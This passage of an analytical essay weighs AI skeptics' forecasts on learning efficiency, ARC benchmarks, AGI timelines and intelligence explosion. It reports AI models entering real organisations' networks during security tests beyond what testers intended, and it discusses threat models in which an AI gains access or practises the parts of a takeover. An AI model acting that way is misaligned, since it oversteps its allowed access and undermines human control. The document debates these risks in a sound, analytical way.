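- Making models 100 times bigger would improve them but would not transform what they could do.
- The methods companies were using would "go some distance and then peter out".
- A system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would take 5 to 20 years, which means between November 2030 and November 2045.

Nobody has tested the first forecast by itself, because companies changed their training methods while they scaled up. The second looks doubtful a year later. In that time the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, and an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. But Sutskever didn't say how far "some distance" was, so a year of progress doesn't refute him. Strong sales wouldn't either, because he thought AI companies could earn enormous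 revenue after their progress had stalled.

The third forecast can be checked, but not soon. It would be wrong if such a system arrived before November 2030. Its range is wide enough to include most dates a moderate skeptic might choose.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence against his claim about generalization, because the model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. They don't settle whether the claim holds for the kind of work he had in mind, which has no score and often no clear task. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue what he calls a different technical approach, which would be worth much less if the current one were enough.

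Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a related argument that language models fall short because they stop learning once training ends. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. His estimate can't be checked because intelligence has no agreed unit.

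### Patel's change of mind

Patel argued the optimists' case against Chollet in 2024, but by the middle of 2025 he was making a skeptical argument of his own, that language models can't learn on the job. A new employee becomes far more useful in the first six months by watching colleagues, making mistakes and picking up how the firm does things. A model stays about as useful as it was on its first day unless its developers train it again.

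In the interview with Sutskever, Patel separated how much data a model needs from how hard it is to teach a model anything without a score. A senior researcher can teach a junior one by showing them code and explaining how they think. To teach a model the same thing, engineers usually have to turn each lesson into a task with a checkable answer. A model could improve to need much less data and still be hard to teach without a score.

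His forecasts at the time were cautious. The summary of Limitless Podcast's *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, a July 2025 interview, gives his estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of AGI would be a little over one in four by the end of 2030 and would reach 50% around the end of 2036.

Patel changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. After three months of arguing with people about it and watching AI's results in mathematics, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly happen in 2027. "The better part of a decade" means more than five years, so his old date was 2031 at the earliest, and he brought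 it forward by at least a year and probably much more. The change since July 2025 is even larger, because his forecast then was for AGI, a less demanding milestone than superintelligence.

AI's results in mathematics persuaded Patel because he thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is good at. Models had been solving problems by trying a huge number of approaches and connecting ideas from distant fields. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that machine learning doesn't need that depth. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, whether or not anyone understands it.

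He also gives evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

- METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
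- At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

METR's finding is the strongest of these because it comes from outsiders and concerns progress. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers used AI, and that use could rise sevenfold without speeding up the research. Anthropic's figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work.

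Cindy Wu argued on X that Patel had skipped the hardest step and most of the work in building AGI, which is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a new video game. He added that researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation and it turned out to be good at nearly everything else, so an improvement on a narrow measure can carry over to other tasks.

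Patel kept his older argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after the essay, he said that models still lacked basic learning abilities and were "currently worse than humans at almost everything". He said GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't be his video editor. He now expects narrow AI systems working as AI researchers to find the missing abilities and make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

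One of his examples was out of date. He called the ability to learn new video games quickly one of the key differences between people and current AI, but nearly three months earlier Astra had beaten the human baseline on games it had never seen. He could fairly reply that ARC's games are tiny and wait for the player to move, while most commercial games are long and fast. Astra's result is still evidence against his general claim.

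### A one-in-a-thousand forecast

The argument also persuaded people outside AI research. In October 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry that AGI is close, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and considered it less likely than the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the US presidency in 2028.

The definition behind this forecast is close to the Foundation's. An AGI would have to learn from as few examples as a person does and be as good at handling new situations, as reliable and as creative. In another post, the writer said that language models had made no progress on data efficiency or generalization. One example of how much practice deep learning needs was AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It started from 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game,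 and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

The claim of "no progress" is hard to reconcile with o3, which solved most of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from about three examples each. AlphaStar is also weak evidence about language models, because it learned one game from scratch, while language models bring a great deal of knowledge to each new task.

Unlike many skeptics, the writer proposed tests that they were sure language models would fail. In one, a model would play a video game it had never seen or, if the game was slow enough, tell a person what to do. GPT-6 Astra passed a very similar test eleven months later. The writer also noted that no language model had produced a new scientific insight, and did not expect models to improve quickly at acting on their own. The mathematical results of 2026 have made the first point out of date, and Anthropic's reliance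 on Claude for its own research is evidence against the second.

The forecast about AGI stays open until October 2032, but its probability of under 0.1% was too low even on the evidence of 2025. The writer claimed a little over 95% confidence in the argument against AGI, which leaves a nearly 5% chance that the argument is wrong about how hard AGI is. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2032 in that case, the overall chance would be about 1%, ten times the stated limit. To stay under 0.1%, the writer would have to think AGI very unlikely by 2032 even if the argument were wrong.

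A commenter made a similar point, arguing that hardly anyone in 2018 would have believed that a method described in one or two papers would within seven years produce programs that passed nearly every written exam. The writer replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, but it shows only that seven years can be too short, not that it almost certainly will be, as the forecast requires.

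### Mitchell's tests of understanding

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has contributed more through experiments than forecasts. She wants to know whether a system that solves a puzzle has grasped the idea behind it or found a shortcut that will fail on the next one. This bears on efficiency because someone who learns what "inside" means from three examples can use it in many other puzzles, while someone who relies on shortcuts has to learn a new one each time.

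Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, built a set of easy ARC-style puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "above and below", "same and different" and "count". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids. The researchers recruited 482 people online and excluded 67 who gave nonsensical explanations or failed the simplest puzzles. These exclusions may have raised the human average somewhat. People and machines had three guesses per grid. People averaged over 90% on 11 of the 16 concepts, while GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of them.

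In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave the same 480 grids to three reasoning models. This time they counted only the first guess, and they rescored the 2023 human data the same way.

| Solver | Puzzle format | Guesses allowed | Grids correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 3 | 91% |
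| Winning program of the 2020 ARC contest | Text | 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | Text | 3 | 19% |
| People | Images | 1 | 73% |
| o3, medium reasoning | Text | 1 | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 1 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 1 | 60.2% |
| o3, medium reasoning | Images | 1 | 5.6% |
| o3, medium reasoning, able to run Python | Images | 1 | 29.2% |

The best model had caught up with people on text puzzles. The image scores fit a weaker version of LeCun's view, that models trained mostly on text are much worse at interpreting images than text.

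The group also asked each model to state its rule in words. Team members sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each color, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

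About 27% of the grids o3 solved came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. This version of o3 could run Python and solved 75.6% of the grids. When four team members independently sorted the same rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time. The stated rules also matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases the team examined, so they are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles.

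The difference may be smaller than it looks from those percentages. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If only answers with a clearly intended rule count, people solved about 54% of all the grids and o3 at most about 55%. If every unclassified rule was also the intended one, the figure for people rises to 68%. The true gap is therefore between zero and about 13 points. People also saw colors and not numbers, so they couldn't use a shortcut based on color codes.

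The researchers also found that scores could understate a model's ability at abstraction. When given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but drew the correct grid for only 29%.

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues in Mitchell's group also doubted that a search through combinations of hand-written grid operations would come close to human performance on ARC, however many operations it had. They were more skeptical than Chollet on this point. Their doubt has held up so far. AlexNot, a recent program of this kind, solved only 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 60% for the average person.

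They also did not believe that anyone could automatically generate interesting and varied puzzles about a concept without building a machine that understood it. Three years later, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of Mitchell's colleagues, did roughly that. Its generator combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, and it made 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. People had to correct 6% of the puzzles, but an independent annotator could identify the intended concept in 97%. The generator doesn't understand the concepts, although the people who wrote its constraints did, so the original claim was too strong.

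The new puzzles have ten test grids each, so a shortcut is more likely to fail on at least one. The best model the researchers tried, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If the model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. If it either fully grasped a rule or missed it completely, it would get all ten right 63% of the time. The actual 23% lies between these, so the model often had a rule that was partly right or that it applied unreliably.

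The study tested no people, which limits what its results show. A person who made random errors on 9% of grids, the error rate in the 2023 study, would also get all ten right only 39% of the time. The study used fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models might do much better.

The most direct evidence about learning efficiency came from VARC, a small network the researchers trained from scratch on the new puzzles. It got all ten grids right in 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58% with 24 examples. A network of this kind can learn the rules but needs many more examples than ARC gives.

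Another finding counts against the idea that models only store surface patterns. The researchers looked at how Qwen represents a puzzle internally after reading the examples. They compared each puzzle with one that used the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, and one that used a different operation. In the model's middle layers, the puzzle's representation was closer to that of the same-operation puzzle 73% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this structure to find its answers.

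### Who revised and on what evidence

Patel revised his dates the most, and did so within about three months. Chollet also moved his dates earlier, but he was reacting to evidence about learning itself, while Patel was reacting to AI's success at problems with checkable answers. Patel still agrees with the skeptics that models learn badly, but he now rejects their conclusion that AGI must therefore be far off. If AI can do research without learning the way people do, the inefficiency of today's models is weak evidence of when better ones will arrive.

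Mitchell's group has not revised its view. In 2023 she and her colleagues wrote that a system able to solve most of the puzzles for a concept would probably have a rich understanding of it. When o3 solved most of the puzzles, her group examined its rules and concluded that accuracy can overstate what a model understands. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) went further, with a test that examines a model's grasp of each ARC rule in five ways instead of only asking it to apply the rule to a new grid. The test includes 50 new handmade puzzles, so that models can't rely on having seen the public ones.

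Mitchell's group found real shortcuts, and published results that favored the models as well as results that didn't, which weakens the possible objection that it changed its standard from the high accuracy it asked for in 2023. A better criticism is that its study of stated rules covered models that were well over a year old by December 2026. The same analysis of GPT-6 Astra's rules would show whether shortcuts have become rarer as accuracy has risen. If they have, the group's position will be harder to defend.

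## What the skeptics said about AI risk and what they changed

Chollet, Knoop and LeCun all think fear of an AI catastrophe is misplaced, partly because they think machines learn poorly. The argument below is a rough summary pieced together from their separate essays and interviews.

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself only if it had general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently.
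3. Current systems don't have that ability.
4. Current systems are therefore tools, and the harm they do comes from the people who use them.

Events can test every part of the skeptics' argument except its definition of general intelligence. A catastrophe caused by a narrow system would refute the claim that only general systems are dangerous, though years without one do little to confirm it. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are direct evidence about whether current systems learn efficiently. The skeptics' conclusion would be wrong if a system did serious harm that none of its users intended.

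The argument also has a gap. An AI would probably need broad abilities to overpower humanity, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, but it wouldn't need to have learned them efficiently. It could have learned each one through an enormous amount of practice, as OpenAI Five did with Dota 2.

### Why Chollet did not expect an intelligence explosion

Chollet wrote his main essay on the subject in November 2017, before ARC. It argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. The idea is that if an AI could design a better AI, the better one could design one better still, and machines would soon leave people far behind. Chollet explains this fairly in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, where he says that an AI able to solve the problem of building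 AI "could start tweaking its own algorithm".

Nine days after the essay came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet argued, against the believers, that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone does not improve the mind in proportion. He doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in the body of an octopus, and he pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He wrote that a whole civilization designs AI, using its books, computers and mathematics, and that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in the process.

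Chollet's forecast rests mostly on other bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves quickly, the parts that haven't improved start to hold it back. His main example was science, where researchers have to study longer and specialize more narrowly as knowledge grows. He judged that physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. On his website, he similarly sums up a 2012 essay by saying that scientific progress has been linear despite exponentially growing resources. He expected AI to become part of this process without changing it, so that civilization's intelligence would keep growing "at a roughly linear pace".

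Yudkowsky replied that much of this would also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies and surroundings too, and the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets is no evidence about whether people can. He thought the small differences between human brains, which all share nearly the same design, were a poor guide to what other designs could do.

His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. Chollet was right that a mind needs some experience of a problem, but this doesn't show that it needs a lot or that getting it takes long. The same reply applies to the whole efficiency argument. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, but gets through it 1,000 times as fast by running many copies at once. Both would finish learning on the same day, even though the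 machine is far less intelligent by Chollet's formula.

Yudkowsky said that a graph of the world economy refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. He largely agreed that recent science had been linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. Neither example settles much about AI. The world economy grows exponentially, but a few percent a year is far from an explosion, and AIs doing research don't have to work the way human institutions do.

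### The danger Chollet did fear

Four months later, Chollet published *What Worries Me About AI*, about companies that use AI to manipulate their users. That month, Facebook faced criticism over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet* reports his warning that Facebook could become a "totalitarian panopticon". He said Facebook built detailed psychological profiles of over two billion people, ran large experiments in changing their behavior, and wanted the best AI in the world. He asked AI researchers not to help the company.

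A company that can see how each person reacts and choose what they see next can keep adjusting what it shows them until they behave as it wants. Chollet's remedy was to give people AI they control themselves.

His fear doesn't fit the four-step argument very well. A system that steers two billion people would learn from a vast amount of data, so it could be very inefficient by his formula, yet he thought it could help bring about totalitarian control. He already accepted in 2018, then, that AI without general intelligence could do enormous harm, though he blamed the company rather than the machine. His warning can't be checked as a forecast because he didn't say how much manipulation would count or by when.

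### Looking before regulating

In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Knoop called the danger of superintelligence a "mythical story" and said governments should "look at what the systems can and can't do" before deciding what to allow. He acknowledged the argument that the possible harm may be bad enough to justify a pause now, but said a pause would cut off good futures too early, because AGI still needed new ideas and might never become useful without them.

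His doubts about scaling therefore affected his view of policy. If new ideas are scarce, rules that discourage researchers do a lot of harm, whereas a pause would lose little and allow more time for safety work if making models bigger is nearly enough.

Knoop's approach works only if the evidence arrives early enough for a government to act on it. The White House took about five and a half months to produce a national AI plan, from its request for comments in February 2025 to publication in late July. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly perfect in slightly less time, and a plan is still far from being a law. Knoop was right that progress would come in steps, but he also expected the steps to give society a lot of time.

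Chollet's commitment to openness makes regulation harder to time. The ARC Prize requires winners to put their code in the public domain, and Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that it was "really sad" that leading laboratories had stopped publishing. Openness lets outsiders check the work and build on it. But while a regulator can order a company to switch off a model, nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied, so a regulator who waited to see what a winning entry could do would be unable to withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous.

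### What the Foundation told the White House

In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) submitted its own advice for the plan, recommending that the US lead on global AI standards, set up a government hub for benchmarking, and support independent testing organizations. The threat it discussed most was that China would set the standards and put American companies at a disadvantage. It mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks once, in a list of subjects that working groups might cover.

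In its July response to the finished plan, ARC Prize (2025) was pleased that the plan included all three recommendations. The response did not discuss catastrophic risk. To show why testing matters, ARC Prize pointed out that its own tests had detected o3's sudden jump in ability in December 2024.

An outside group measured o3's jump and explained it publicly on the day OpenAI announced the model, which is good evidence for Knoop's approach. But OpenAI had chosen to have o3 tested and was advertising the result. A policy of looking first also has to work for companies that would prefer not to be tested, and for abilities they don't want to advertise.

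The Foundation exists to build benchmarks and unsurprisingly wrote about them, so its silence on catastrophe is weak evidence of its founders' views on the subject.

### "Unstoppable" and "harmless"

Summify's and MEXC's summaries of a March 2026 interview, both titled *François Chollet*, report that Chollet considered AI progress inevitable. According to Summify, he advised people to learn as much as they could about their own fields and use AI in them, because expertise makes the tools more useful.

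Whether anyone can stop AI depends on politics and economics, not on how efficiently machines learn. The answer also doesn't show whether AI is safe. Someone who thought AI was both unstoppable and dangerous would have more reason to worry than someone who thought a pause was possible.

Summify also reports his guess that AGI could be a program of under 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. Such a program might be harder to control than today's models, which need expensive computers. It would fit on any phone, so only the store of knowledge and the cost of running the program would limit its spread.

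In October 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." One of his reasons is the efficiency argument. He thinks today's systems understand the world less well than a house cat does, so it is too early to worry about controlling machines smarter than people. He also argues that a machine will have no urge for power unless its designers build one in, which could be true however well machines learn.

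Critics usually reply to that second argument that a system can do harm without any urge for power, because access to money, computers or passwords helps with almost any task. If a locked door keeps the system from finishing a job it was given, it has a reason to get through the door.

### What happened in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. These incidents complicate the claim that AI's harms come from its users, because the testers didn't intend them. A skeptic can fairly answer that people had told the models to attack computers, so these were accidents with a dangerous tool. But most tools don't choose their own route into someone else's network, so calling these models tools stretches the word.

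The claim that current systems don't learn efficiently is also weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has beaten ARC Prize's human baseline on unfamiliar games. The skeptics can still say that small games are too narrow to count.

Chollet's 2017 forecast became easier to test once AI began doing part of the work of AI research. METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, probably mostly because of AI. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck, because if they weren't, adding AI should not have made much difference.

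It doesn't refute his forecast of steady progress, because a single doubling is compatible with steady growth, exponential growth or an explosion. A simple model shows how they would differ later. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Call the speed of research $A$ and the total amount of research done so far $R$. Past discoveries make the AI faster at research, but new ones get harder to find. One way to write this is

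$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = A$$

In the equation on the right, research accumulates at speed $A$. The number $r$ is lower when good ideas run out faster. If the first doubling of speed takes 12 months, the time the next two take depends on $r$.

| $r$ | Research speed over time | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Grows linearly | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
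| 1 | Grows exponentially | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | Explodes | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Chollet's "roughly linear pace" corresponds to $r = 0.5$ in this model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a more detailed model in which the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which corresponds to $r$ above 1 in the simple model. Forethought thinks the first systems to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

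It also examines two obstacles much like the bottlenecks Chollet had in mind. A fixed supply of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them, such as finding methods that make training faster.

Another doubling of Anthropic's speed by the middle of 2027 would look like the start of an explosion, while one that took until late 2028 would fit Chollet's forecast. Real measurements will be much messier because people still lead most of the company's research and its computing power is not fixed. A change in either could affect the speed without providing much evidence about $r$. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies mainly on an estimate of this kind, so it has the same weakness.

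The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether the essay was right either. Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, which would be hard to defend now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's system has answered hundreds of other open questions. But computers can check every step of a proof, so faster progress in mathematics doesn't show that physics or medicine will speed up as well. Chollet also held progress to a stricter standard than the number of results. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he treats the growing number of papers as a measure of the resources science consumes. He would presumably want to know how significant the new proofs are, and mathematicians have barely begun to work that out.

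### The best case for each side

The skeptics can best fill the gap in their argument by saying that an AI could not practice taking over the world millions of times. AI is strongest at tasks such as games, code and proofs, where it can make millions of attempts and check each result. An AI that attempted a takeover would face people who noticed and fought back, in a situation unlike anything in its training, and it would have to succeed almost the first time. On this view, efficient learning is the ability that would make AI dangerous, and a test like ARC-AGI-3 is a sensible way to watch for it. The skeptics can add that no AI system has yet caused anything close to a catastrophe.

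Critics can accept all of that and still argue that if inefficient learning was what kept people safe, Astra's success at unfamiliar games should worry the skeptics. If it doesn't, the skeptics must have been relying on something else. The skeptics can reasonably reply that the games are too small to matter, but then they should say in advance what result would matter.

On the point about practice, the critics reply that an AI can practice the parts of a takeover separately, on simulated computer networks and in conversations with the millions of people who talk to chatbots every day. It would still have to combine the parts for the first time, but much less of the task would be new. In that case, a policy of waiting for evidence works only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

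Chollet argued that bottlenecks must eventually stop any self-improving system. In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that physical limits exist, but pointed out that a supernova has a limit too and nobody could survive one. The skeptics' argument requires bottlenecks to appear while people can still control the system, which is a much stronger claim than that they will appear eventually.

The critics now have the stronger argument. The defense based on practice was good in 2024, when the best models failed at simple unfamiliar puzzles, but it depended on that weakness, which is now much smaller.

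### Did their views of risk change with their dates?

A shorter timeline should make a person more worried about the near future, even if they think AGI will probably be safe. For example, someone might think AGI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2032 rises from 20% to 60%, the chance of a catastrophe around then triples, from 0.4% to 1.2%. Chollet and Knoop did not give figures like these in their essays and interviews, so their risk estimates are much harder to track than their predicted dates for AGI.

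Some of Chollet's assumptions have changed since 2017. Yudkowsky quotes him as writing in an essay that year that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and imagining superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries". By 2026 he was running a company trying to build AGI and expected it to arrive within a few years. These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because in 2017 he meant that no mind can be good at every possible problem, while his later definition covers only the range of problems humans face. Superhuman AI could also take much longer than AGI. Still, centuries and a few years are very different timescales. The essay's title has also become milder, from "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in Yudkowsky's reply to "Implausibility" on Chollet's website now.

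The group's view of what holds research back has also shifted. Chollet wrote in 2017 that brains weren't the bottleneck. In 2024 Knoop told Sequoia Capital that without AGI, progress would always be "rate limited" by the human in the loop, and he hoped for AI that could discover how to build AI. Summify reports that Ndea aims to remove humans from the improvement process altogether. People who think humans slow AI research should expect it to speed up when machines replace them, which is the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion.

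None of this shows a changed view of catastrophic risk. After o3 had shortened Chollet's timeline, the Foundation's July 2025 statement was about openness, testing and international competition, and summaries of his March 2026 interview describe him as an optimist. Both are consistent with what he and Knoop had said before. LeCun's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* came two months before o3, so it can't show how he reacted to later models.

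Astra came out after all of these statements. In their widely quoted comments on it, Chollet and Knoop discussed the speed of progress and whether the model was AGI, not danger. Neither is known to have said that he revised his views on catastrophic risk, though either may have done so privately.

The Foundation has said that it may include recursive self-improvement in ARC-AGI-4. If it does, Chollet's organization will be measuring a process that he argued in 2017 could not lead to runaway growth in intelligence.
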